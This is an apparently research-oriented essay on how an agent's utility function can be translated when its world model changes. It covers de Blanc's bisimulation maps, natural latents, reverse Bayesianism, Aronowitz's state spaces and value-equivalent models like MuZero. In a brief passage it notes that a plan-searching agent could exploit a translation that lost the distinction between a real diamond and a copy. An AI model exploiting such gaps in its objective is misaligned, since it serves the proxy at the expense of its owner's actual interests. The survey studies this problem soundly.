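When a state splits, composition gives each new state the utility of the old one. But the owner may never have thought about synthetic diamonds, so giving both kinds a 10 adds an assumption to her old preferences. A designer who foresees a split can decide in advance how to value the new states. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* describes an imaginary agent that wants as much diamond as possible, and defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. If the agent later discovers isotopes, it will value all carbon isotopes equally.

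*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) studies how a rational agent revises its utilities when its concepts become finer or coarser. If the agent's utilities are what Dietrich calls classical, the utility of a coarse outcome is the weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes within it. For example, an owner might assign her diamond a utility of 10 before she distinguishes natural diamonds from synthetic ones. If 80% of diamonds like hers are natural, her new utilities could be 11 for natural and 6 for synthetic, or 12 and 2, because both pairs average to 10. Her old utility therefore limits the new ones but doesn't determine them.

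A merger needs weights too. If nine in ten of the objects that appear on the pedestal are real diamonds, the merged state scores 9. The translated utility function then contains a belief, which can go out of date. A plan that lets a visitor swap the diamond for glass makes the nine-in-ten figure false, but the state still scores 9. Dietrich also shows that, without classical utilities, an agent that judges the merged outcome afresh could value it above both the outcomes that went into it.

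Moving a boundary raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be anywhere along the four metres that now count as "at the pedestal". Three of those metres were in the old state worth 10 and one was in the old state worth 0, so the new state is worth 7.5. An agent that can remember both the old and new boundaries does better, because it can divide the floor into three parts and treat the change as a split.

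The disappearing burglar is the hardest case. Suppose the system gets a utility of 10 when he is in prison and 0 when he is at large, and then learns that the thefts were unrelated. No new state matches either old one, so any translation map would be arbitrary. Composition would work if the old ontology had included a state for "no such burglar" with its own utility, which is why the simplest version of the ghost example caused so little trouble. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong similarly contrasts a car painted a slightly different colour, which is trivially still a car, with an extreme change of ontology, after which it may not be clear what to do.

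Writers disagree about how much of a utility function normally survives a change of ontology. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* compares keeping one's values to "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still reproduce familiar observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise and set. In an essay on what makes a good ontology, Constantin argues instead that changing one's ontology generally changes one's values. People who don't believe that civil rights exist can't make them a priority, and nobody could want to explore other planets before learning that there were any. She would have an agent accept only those changes to its ontology that are compatible with its current values. That works for concepts the agent can choose to adopt, but the agent may see evidence that the burglar doesn't exist without choosing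 to.

### Searching for the map

De Blanc proposed a way to compute φ from the two models. Each model has a finite set of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and then produces an observation. For each action x, the matrix Tˣ holds the transition probabilities, with one column for each starting state. The matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

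He sets three requirements for the map:

- It should depend only on the structure of the models, so the names of the states are irrelevant.
- If the models differ only in those names, the map should match their states exactly.
- If the models are nearly the same in structure, the map should be close to an exact match.

He therefore looks for both φ and a second map, ψ, that goes from old states to new ones. Together, they should let either model simulate the other, a property called bisimulation. The result of an action in the new model can be predicted by translating the present state into the old model with φ, applying the old transition matrix T₀ˣ, and translating the result back with ψ. The product ψT₀ˣφ should therefore be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, A₀φ should be close to A₁, since both models should predict the same observations. Both conditions should also hold in the other direction.

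De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

It is zero when the two are equal, and large when q gives a low probability to something that is likely under p. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

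(The paper prints an extra map in each of the terms with A, which can't be right because the sizes of the matrices don't fit.)

His test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

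| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying them by the matrix gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer.

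The goal was easy to translate because the agent's sensors identify both ends. Had the agent wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same matrix would have given utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would go to the fourth of the five places and count the third as about half as good. This interprets the goal as "one step from the right end" rather than "two steps from the left end", although the original goal doesn't specify which is correct.

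De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the states at the ends, but the middle state of the five-state model maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276, because the other model has only four states. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

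### The right map and its mirror image

The first requirement, that names are irrelevant, limits the method. Suppose the old model has a symmetry, meaning that some of its states can be exchanged without changing any transition or observation probability. Let P be the matrix that makes the exchange. Then P⁻¹T₀ˣP = T₀ˣ for every action x, and A₀P = A₀.

Take any pair of maps φ and ψ, and replace them with their mirror images, Pφ and ψP⁻¹. Two of the four terms in the criterion stay the same because the products don't change:

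(ψP⁻¹)T₀ˣ(Pφ) = ψT₀ˣφ and A₀(Pφ) = A₀φ

In the other two terms, the approximations become PφT₁ˣψP⁻¹ and A₁ψP⁻¹, which are the earlier approximations with the old states exchanged. The same exchange leaves T₀ˣ and A₀ unchanged, and the divergences can be summed in any order, so these terms don't change either. The criterion therefore gives both maps the same score. But if the utility function treats the exchanged states differently, the two maps can lead to opposite goals.

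Suppose a security system's old model has two states, "real diamond" and "perfect copy". The system can wait or swap the stones, and the camera image is the same either way, so exchanging the two states changes none of the model's predictions. The system then adopts a new model that also tracks the temperature of the vault. The right map between the models assigns a utility of 10 to every new state that contains the real diamond, but a search from a random starting point may instead end at the map that assigns 10 to every new state that contains the copy.

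Any other method that ignores names must also treat the two states alike. It could avoid choosing by blending the two maps equally, but every state would then score 5 and the system would have no reason to guard anything. The corridor doesn't have this problem because its actions and sensors distinguish left from right. The vault's owner needs extra information to break the tie, such as the starting state, which de Blanc's criterion doesn't use. If she knows that the real diamond was in the vault on the first day, and both models represent that day, she can require φ to match the two starting states.

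### One fixed model and its refinements

De Blanc imagined that programmers would write a utility function for one concrete ontology and a procedure would translate it to all the others before the agent started running. In Kosoy's model, the translation is part of the agent's hypotheses, so no separate search is needed.

Her agent has a fixed "ontological model" with states, a starting state and a reward for each state. The model deliberately leaves the dynamics open by giving, for each state and action, a set of permitted probability distributions over the next state. Each hypothesis the agent considers has its own, usually finer, states and an interpretation map from those states to the fixed ones. The map must send the hypothesis's starting state to the fixed starting state, and the hypothesis's dynamics must fit those of the fixed model. Each of the hypothesis's states gets the reward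 of the fixed state it maps to.

Suppose the fixed model has only the states "inside" and "gone", and allows any probability from 0.5 to 1 that a diamond inside the vault will still be there the next day. One hypothesis distinguishes a locked vault, where the diamond stays with probability 0.99, from an unlocked one, where it stays with probability 0.6. The locked and unlocked states both map to "inside", so both are worth 10. Another hypothesis might describe the vault atom by atom, provided it specified which arrangements count as "inside". The agent can't consider a hypothesis in which the diamond stays with probability 0.2, because the fixed model requires at least 0.5.

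This turns most changes of ontology into splits. Old states never merge, because every hypothesis has to preserve the distinctions in the fixed model. If a boundary moves, the hypothesis must keep track of both the old boundary and the new one. A kind of thing can also disappear, as long as the fixed model has states without it. But if every state in the fixed model includes a burglar, every hypothesis must include one too.

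The mirror-image problem also remains, because two hypotheses can make identical predictions but differ on whether a state is the real diamond or the copy. Kosoy acknowledges that what such an agent can learn in this case is an open question. If the agent initially gives the real-diamond hypothesis a probability of 0.9, the state will be worth 9 to it, and no observation will change that. The owner could choose the initial probabilities to break the tie, but they would then reflect part of what she wants as well as what she believes.

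Demski first worried that an agent that leaves the microscopic details open would be too cautious. It might avoid any unusual science experiment for fear of destroying the world. Kosoy replied that only the fixed model leaves those details open, while the hypotheses can be as specific as ordinary physics.

Demski's deeper objection is that people's values may not come from a single ontology. Someone might see society partly as an economist does and partly as a hippie does, with different entities in each view, and value something in each. Demski doubts that any one hypothesis about people's values could capture how people move between such views. Combining the values would take philosophical work that may never be finished, so he wants a theory of preference that doesn't require a final list of what matters.

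The vault's owner might have this problem on a small scale. As a piece of property, her diamond is worth 10 to her, and so is any identical stone. As her grandmother's keepsake, it is also worth 10, but an identical stone is worth nothing. Averaging over the two descriptions would value a replacement at 5, as though she were unsure which description was correct, when she knows that both are. She has to decide how much each description matters to her, and she can't derive that from either ontology.

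Kosoy thinks a suitable fixed model clearly exists, even if nobody can write it down. If she cares about people, her utility function comes with a model of what a person is, with many adjustable details. She sees no reason why mathematics should reconcile economists with hippies. She thinks people are only partly coherent, and that an AI should learn how their preferences change as a fact about them. This is a reasonable way to divide the problem, but it means that her model describes an ideal agent, and an AI that serves real people would need more.

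### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell prove their guarantee for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. If Alice is the old world model and Bob is the new one, that function is the translation map φ.

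The theorem uses two conditions:

- Mediation: given the value of the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The latent therefore accounts for everything that either observable reveals about the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice's guarantee then holds for every latent Bob could use if and only if her own latent is natural.

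Redundancy is enough because X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed. Each of them still determines the value of Alice's latent, and the two values always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This choice satisfies mediation, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well.

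The theorem guarantees that, of the four changes, splitting is the worst that can happen to Alice's states. None of Bob's states can overlap two of hers. If Bob's latent is also natural, their states match one to one.

One of their examples is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, which is redundancy. Given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent, which is mediation. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

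In their coin example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side wins each batch. She initially considers every bias equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The winning side is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually have the same winner. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

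The approximate theorem limits the uncertainty in a translation to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, here 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone whose model contains only the bias can therefore work out the winning side almost exactly. The winning side isn't a natural latent, because the batches have more in common than their winner. Batches from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and from one that lands heads 90% usually have the same winner but very different totals.

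### What the guarantee leaves out

A given pair of observables may not have a natural latent. An exact one exists only if some fact can be determined with certainty from either observable alone, and the two observables are independent given that fact. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate.

What an agent values need not be a natural latent either. Suppose two cameras watch the pedestal, and neither can distinguish the diamond from a perfect copy. Whether something that looks like the diamond is there can be a natural latent, because it can be determined from either image and the remaining noise in the two images may be independent. Whether the real diamond is there is not a natural latent, because it can't be determined from either image. A new model could use the first camera's image as its latent, predict both images as well as before, and contain no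 information about whether the stone is real. The theorem then guarantees a translation for the diamond's apparent presence, which a thief could fake with a copy, but not for the real diamond's presence, which is what the owner cares about.

She could choose different observables. If she had a heat test and a microscope that could each identify real diamonds, "real" might be natural over their two readings. But she has to know which instruments bear on what she values, and for some values there may be none. The happiness of a friend who disappeared ten years ago may leave no observable trace, let alone two separate ones.

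The approximate theorem can also miss rare cases, because it measures average uncertainty. If one object in 1,000 on the pedestal is a copy, the uncertainty about whether the present one is real is only about 0.011 bits. A translation could therefore stay within a limit of 0.12 bits and still lose the distinction between diamonds and copies altogether. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans could then exploit the lost distinction, as it could exploit errors in a fitted map between two networks.

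The theorem can give some help to de Blanc's temperature agent if the agent chooses its observables carefully. Readings from two good thermometers would be a good choice for X₁ and X₂, because both models can predict them and each reading gives the temperature with only a small error. The positions and velocities of atoms in two parts of the room would work less well, because the quantum model doesn't describe atoms in that way and so doesn't make the same predictions about them. With the thermometer readings, the agent could keep its goal even though its definition of temperature had failed. The old model only needs to have been right about the thermometers, and the two models may disagree about other observables.

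### Preferences under growing awareness

Economists have a related problem with new products. In 1966, Kelvin Lancaster complained that consumer theory required replacing the whole utility function whenever a new good appeared, even if people's preferences among the old goods were completely known. Karni and Vierø quote this complaint in their work on growing awareness, which is what happens when people discover possibilities they had never considered.

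*Reverse Bayesianism* (2010) proposes that when a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of familiar events stay the same, as does the person's ranking of lotteries over familiar outcomes. Suppose the vault's owner gives a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being inside and 0.1 to its being gone, and then realises that it might have been replaced with a copy. If she gives this new possibility a probability of 0.2, the other two become 0.72 and 0.08, still in the ratio nine to one. Her utilities for the familiar outcomes also keep their relative sizes, but the rule leaves her free to decide how bad a copy would be.

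Dietrich's theory extends this to outcomes that split or merge. The utilities of unaffected outcomes may change only through a new choice of zero and unit. If "safe", "damaged" and "gone" were worth 10, 4 and 0, they could become 6, 3 and 1, but not 6, 5 and 1, because "damaged" must stay 40% of the way from "gone" to "safe". Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also allow a discovery to rule out states that a person had thought possible. Their theory covers the burglar if his existence was one possibility among others, because the person can give it a probability of zero. It doesn't determine what the person should want if every old outcome involved him.

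Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule. In their counterexample, someone planning a day at the beach gives sun and cloud a probability of 0.4 each and leaves 0.2 for weather she hasn't thought of. She expects that once she has thought of it, she will consider either sun or cloud three times as likely as the other, but she doesn't yet know which. Her probabilities for sun and cloud are equally likely to become 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6. Each averages 0.4, so her present beliefs already account for what she expects to think later. But she is certain that the ratio between them will change, which violates reverse Bayesianism.

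For preferences, they defend a principle they call Preference Awareness Reflection. If a person predicts that nothing will change before some later time except that her awareness will grow, she shouldn't also predict that her ranking of two options will change. Suppose she wants to go to the beach now but expects that greater awareness would make her prefer to stay at home. She should then be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home, which means paying to act on less awareness. The principle doesn't apply if the experience would transform her basic values. It also doesn't condemn a tired father of toddlers who has a vasectomy because he expects to be tempted by another child later, since he remembers the sleepless nights more vividly now than he will then.

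Hibbard's model-based agents can violate this principle when they foresee that a better model will reverse one of their preferences. The principle implies that something is wrong with such an agent, but it doesn't determine whether the old or the new ranking is right, because Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given.

An agent can also prepare for discoveries it can't describe. Karni and Vierø (2016) let people assign a utility to consequences they can't imagine and that may not exist. Suppose one plan to protect the diamond has a 0.95 chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.05 chance of something the system has no concept for. If the system gives the unknown outcome a utility of −100, the plan is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, and the system will prefer a familiar plan worth 7. The −100 can't come from translating an old utility, because no old state corresponds to the unknown outcome.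 The owner has to choose it based on how cautious she wants the system to be.

All these theories work best when awareness grows by adding possibilities or dividing them more finely. Steele and Stefánsson note that learning can also replace outdated concepts with better ones, as in a scientific revolution. They suspect that this kind of learning differs radically from the kind decision theory describes, and that it may lie outside the theory.

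## Preferences hidden in how possibilities are divided

Translating between ontologies starts from preferences an agent already has. But an ontology can affect an agent's choices before the agent assigns any utilities, because it determines which options the agent compares. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that how people divide up possibilities is part of what they value.

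Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now rejects the rule that keeps meat and dairy apart, and her feelings agree with her new beliefs. Yet when she plans a meal, she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?", and she still counts her days from sunset. Aronowitz thinks Masha values a secular life but still values parts of her old one.

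### How a question changes the plan

Aronowitz uses "state space" for the states and options into which someone divides a decision. A person's state space is narrower than her set of concepts. For example, she can know what jai alai is and never consider playing it.

Suppose Masha orders dinner from a canteen that cooks four dishes, which she enjoys to different degrees:

| | Spicy | Mild |
|---|---|---|
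| Meat | 9 | 1 |
| Dairy | 5 | 6 |

She orders by kind, and the canteen is equally likely to send either dish of that kind. If she asks herself "meat or dairy?", meat is worth (9 + 1) / 2 = 5 and dairy is worth (5 + 6) / 2 = 5.5, so she orders dairy. If she asks "spicy or mild?", spicy is worth (9 + 5) / 2 = 7 and mild is worth (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5, so she orders spicy. Her tastes and her beliefs about the canteen are the same in both cases. (She could also have ordered the spicy meat by name, but neither question suggests it.)

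"Dairy" is worth 5.5 whichever question she asks, as Jeffrey's theory requires. The question only affects which options she compares. An ideal agent would compare all of them, and Aronowitz accepts that her argument doesn't apply to ideal agents.

A question can also leave an option out. If the canteen sold a cheeseburger that Masha would rate 10 for enjoyment, it would fit neither "meat" nor "dairy" as she learned to use the words, so she might never think of ordering it. She would then obey the old rule without assigning any utility to obeying it.

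### Why Aronowitz counts this as valuing

Aronowitz is arguing against the view that a person's values consist entirely of the reward signals in their brain, or of the estimates of future reward that they learn from those signals. Her argument has four steps:

- People's state spaces contain information about values that nobody could derive from their current rewards.
- This information isn't random, because it has intelligible causes in a person's history and surroundings.
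- If state spaces merely reflected people's values, current rewards would explain them.
- The best remaining explanation is that state spaces are part of how people value things.

The third step relies on a contrast with a designed agent. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to escape from hedge mazes. She fixes the reward for escaping, then chooses the map that gives the best results after a penalty for the computation it requires. This robot needs only a floor plan, while a robot that trims the hedges would also need their heights. Someone who saw only the two maps could guess which robot had which job. But the engineer derived each map from a reward, so Aronowitz agrees that these robots' values lie in their rewards alone.

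To show that people are different, Aronowitz cites research on how they divide experience into events. In one study, French speakers watching a video were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, a point where French tends to use a new verb. This is good evidence that divisions can come from something other than current rewards. But a habit that comes from grammar isn't obviously a value, and she knows of no experiment that tests whether abandoned values survive in this way.

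The last step is also open to doubt. Masha's childhood diary contains information about her former values, and we can explain how that information got there, but the diary isn't part of what she values now. Unlike the diary, her state space still guides her choices. But her false beliefs and bad habits also guide her choices, so that isn't enough to make something part of her values.

Aronowitz also argues about what people should do when the way they divide their options conflicts with their rewards. Hamza, for example, always picks the option that is best for birds. When buying windows, he compares single glazing with double and chooses double, which is slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but he doesn't divide his options by coating. If values are only rewards, Hamza should just compare coated windows with uncoated ones. Aronowitz considers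 him ambivalent, so he could also resolve the conflict by caring less about birds.

Zaid is the reverse case. He has no interest in birds, but he makes plans with a brother who does, and gradually picks up his brother's way of dividing the options. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to start caring about birds. She isn't sure that readers will share this intuition. Her view explains how someone could improve a set of values that was already coherent, which is hard to account for if values are only rewards. But if Zaid has merely copied a habit, it is unclear why the habit should give him a reason to care about birds.

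### When a description changes the probabilities

Economists have usually attributed such effects to belief. In Ahn and Ergin's *Framing Contingencies* (2007), a decision-maker gives a weight ν(E) to each event E. When someone describes the possibilities to her as a list E₁, …, Eₙ, she gives Eᵢ the probability

μ(Eᵢ) = ν(Eᵢ) / [ν(E₁) + … + ν(Eₙ)]

and then maximises expected utility as usual. Her utilities stay the same for every list. Her probabilities can change, because the weight of an event need not equal the total weight of its parts.

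Ahn and Ergin illustrate this with a mistake by the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who put the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin at 2/3. He gave equal weight to three possibilities: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. If he had split the first possibility according to the result of the second toss, equal weights would have given the correct answer, 3/4.

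In the vault example, suppose the owner herself decides whether to raise the alarm. She lists two possibilities, "safe" and "stolen", and gives them weights of 9 and 1, so the probability that the diamond is safe is 0.9 and she doesn't raise the alarm. A consultant then replaces "stolen" with six ways a thief could have got in. If she gives each of these a weight of 1, the probability that the diamond is safe falls to 9/15 = 0.6, low enough for her to raise the alarm.

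Her choice alone doesn't prove that her beliefs changed, just as choices alone couldn't distinguish the confident security system from the doubtful one. The longer list might have made her care more about thefts rather than think them more likely. Ahn and Ergin's axioms require her to rank prizes the same way however the events are described, but a change in how much she cares wouldn't change that ranking. Ahn and Ergin attribute the whole effect to belief by choosing a fixed utility function.

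Experiments that ask for probabilities directly give better evidence for their reading. In a study they cite, business students at Duke University estimated the chances that recent graduates earned salaries in various ranges. How finely the researchers divided the ranges strongly affected the students' estimates for Harvard law graduates, but had much less effect on their estimates for graduates of their own programme. This fits the idea that descriptions mostly influence people who don't know the facts.

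Grouping options, rather than events, can also affect choices by changing what people believe. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, asked people to choose one of six charities. When the menu listed the three animal charities separately and grouped the three environmental ones, 85% chose an animal charity. When it grouped the animal charities instead, 53% did. Across four kinds of choice, listing items separately raised their share by 36 percentage points. Further experiments suggested that people took the grouping as a sign of what others usually choose.

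The effect doesn't always appear. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) used a method in which people choose sweets from divided bowls. Zax, Bass and colleagues re-examined this method in three experiments with 300 participants and found no clear evidence of the effect.

Ahn and Ergin's model also covers only descriptions of events. In Dietrich's theory, redescribing events can change only probabilities, and redescribing outcomes can change only utilities. Whether an effect counts as belief or preference therefore depends partly on whether a theorist classifies "a dairy dinner" as an event or an outcome.

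### Telic states

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a world model arise together from a goal. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that people group different objects by the purpose they serve. On this account, the only thing cups have in common is that a thirsty person can drink from them.

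In the formal version, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. An agent's policy and its environment determine the probability of each possible experience. A goal is a ranking of these probability distributions, and a telic state (from the Greek *telos*, "end") is a set of distributions that rank equally under the goal. Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat every route as equivalent. If she also wants coffee on the way, she has to separate the routes that pass a café from those that don't.

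The telic distance from a policy π to a telic state S is

R = min D(P ‖ P_π), taken over the distributions P in S

where P_π is the distribution that the policy produces and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used to compare models. Suppose the walker's target is the telic state in which she passes the café on 90% of walks. If her present policy takes her past it on 50%, the distance is

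0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

with natural logarithms. A policy that takes her past it on 80% of walks is only 0.04 away. The distance determines how quickly the chance of matching the target by luck shrinks as the number of walks grows. Over ten walks, the chance of passing the café exactly nine times is about 1% with the first policy and 27% with the second. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to reduce the distance.

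Amir and colleagues also simulate an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line, starting from 0. Its goal is to finish between 1 and 3 and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1. It ignores differences in probability smaller than 0.1, so its policies fall into three telic states: those that favour the good region, those that favour the bad one, and those that favour neither. By default, its steps have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each change it makes to this policy is limited to 1 bit per step. The researchers report that after they shift the good region by 0.5, the agent can no longer reach the corresponding telic state. Their algorithm then adds a state, ranked between the default and the target, from which the agent can reach the target.

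The printed settings don't seem to produce this result. Steps with a mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would require only 0.46 bits, and would take the agent to the shifted region about 28% of the time and to the bad region about 8%. The mechanism is still interesting because the agent's limited capacity produces the new category, and adding that category also changes the agent's goal.

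This framework keeps belief and preference partly separate. Amir and colleagues assume a fixed model of the environment, so the agent's forecasts of what follows from an action don't depend on its goal. The telic states also don't determine the goal, because they show which differences matter to the agent but not which outcomes it prefers. Reversing a ranking leaves the same distributions tied, so an owner who wants her diamond safe and a thief who wants it gone can have the same telic states.

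Masha's case doesn't fit the framework well either, although Amir and colleagues cite Aronowitz's argument in support of it. A telic state leaves out every difference that is irrelevant to the current goal. If Masha no longer cares about mixing meat and dairy, her telic states shouldn't distinguish them. She still does distinguish them, so either she still has the old goal or her categories come from something else.

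### Preference, belief or saved effort

That source could be the effort of thinking. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) defines the value of a representation as the utility of the plan it leads to minus a penalty for each detail it includes. Suppose the penalty is 1.5 for each option Masha considers. Comparing all four dishes is then worth 9 − 6 = 3, while asking "spicy or mild?" is worth 7 − 3 = 4. A coarse division can therefore be sensible without reflecting any belief or preference.

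Asking "meat or dairy?" is worth only 5.5 − 3 = 2.5, so this doesn't explain why Masha keeps the worse question. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* adds a penalty for switching between representations. A model with both penalties explained people's good and bad choices, and their reaction times, in two online studies with 377 and 294 adults. If the switching penalty is 2 for Masha, switching isn't worthwhile for a single dinner, but the gains make up for the penalty by the second.

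Aronowitz agrees that keeping old divisions saves effort. She thinks this is what makes them a good place to store values, since changing values too quickly can be costly too. But the explanation from effort works equally well if the divisions store no values at all. The readings make different predictions about what Masha would do in new conditions:

| Test | Saved effort | Belief | Preference |
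|---|---|---|---|
| Show her every dish, including the cheeseburger, at no extra effort | She orders the cheeseburger | She orders the cheeseburger | She still avoids it |
| Make a good dinner matter much more | She divides the options more finely | No particular change | She gives up more to avoid mixing |
| Offer bets on which dish the canteen will send | Grouping doesn't change her odds | Grouping changes her odds | Grouping doesn't change her odds |

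Aronowitz could rightly object that showing Masha every dish removes the division whose influence is in question. But an influence that disappears as soon as someone mentions a cheeseburger is much more like an oversight than a value. If Masha still avoided the cheeseburger, and would pay to do so, the case that she still cares about the rule would be much stronger.

An observer who can't run such tests may still learn something from ordinary behaviour. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver that tends to leave ice out of its plans, and so drives over patches that a fully attentive driver would avoid. They then tried to explain 100 of its journeys by assuming that it noticed everything and got a reward for driving on ice. The original driver crossed two patches about equally often, but the best-fitting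 simulated driver with a reward for ice crossed mainly the first and sometimes failed to reach its destination. Neglecting ice and liking ice therefore led to different behaviour, and a model of the driver's attention fitted the journeys better.

Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show that the two explanations can be distinguished, so distinguishing them may be harder in other cases. They also knew the driver's other rewards in advance. The owner of a second-hand security system that never checks for glass copies doesn't know the system's other rewards, and would have to work out its preferences and what it fails to check for at the same time.

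## World models shaped by reward, and goals set as distances

A trained world model gets its distinctions from its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, whereas a person's can come from her upbringing or native language. A distinction that doesn't help reduce the loss may disappear from the latents, and then no utility function defined over those latents can depend on it. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a survey, argues that discarding distinctions isn't a defect in itself, because every latent state has to discard something. A model built for control should keep whatever is relevant to value and drop the rest. But the beliefs the agent can hold then depend on what its designers wanted when they trained it.

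Other designers train the model without reward and set a goal afterwards, as a distance from a target vector. The goal then doesn't affect the latents, but it still depends on how training happened to arrange them.

### Models that only have to get values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when a model is good enough for planning. Planning algorithms work out the value of a state s from the values of the states that may follow it, using the Bellman update:

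T[v](s) = E[r(s, a) + γ × v(s′)]

Here a is the action the agent's policy picks, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, v is a function that gives each state a value, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of functions v if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets, even if the models differ in every other way.

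Suppose the vault holds a ruby as well as the diamond, but the owner rewards her security system only for the diamond, with 10 for each day it is inside. The system can keep the vault shut or open it to visitors, who never touch the diamond but steal the ruby half the time. An accurate model predicts that opening the vault leaves the ruby there with probability 0.5. A second model has no variable for the ruby. Since v depends only on the diamond, both models give the same update for every state and action. "Diamond and ruby inside" and "diamond inside, ruby gone" can therefore share a single latent state at no cost in reward. (A telic state similarly leaves out every difference that is irrelevant to a goal.)

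There are four combinations of stones and two actions, so a complete model needs 24 independent probabilities, three for each of the eight pairs of state and action. Predicting the diamond correctly fixes one number for each pair. The other 16 can take almost any values, and they include any information the model could have held about the ruby.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models. With a rich enough set of policies and functions, only the true model remains. Adding a weighted sum of functions already in the set leaves the acceptable models unchanged. An owner whose system already handles separate value functions for both stones can therefore change their relative worth without changing the world model, at least for the policies it covers. This isn't guaranteed if she starts to value a stone that none of the earlier functions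 involved.

A good argument for accepting this limitation is Grimm and colleagues' proof that training a model to predict as accurately as possible can fail to find a value-equivalent model that the same network could have represented. For example, a small network trained to track the visitors, the ruby and the lighting may have too little capacity left for the diamond.

### Where the reward gradient goes

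MuZero is the historical example of a model that learns only what bears on value. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it to plan in games without knowing the rules. An encoder turns observations into a hidden state. A dynamics function takes this state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third function predicts the value of each hidden state and the policy, meaning the moves that a search would favour. The loss adds up the errors over five imagined steps:

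L = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c × ‖θ‖²

The last term discourages large network weights θ. Training passes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight, back from all three predictions through the imagined steps to the encoder. No term requires the hidden state to reconstruct the observation or to match the real state of the game. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects this loss to the value-equivalence principle.

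In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules. Board games suit this kind of training because almost any piece can affect who wins, unlike the ruby, which has no effect on the diamond. A network that predicts the winner therefore has to keep information about most of the board.

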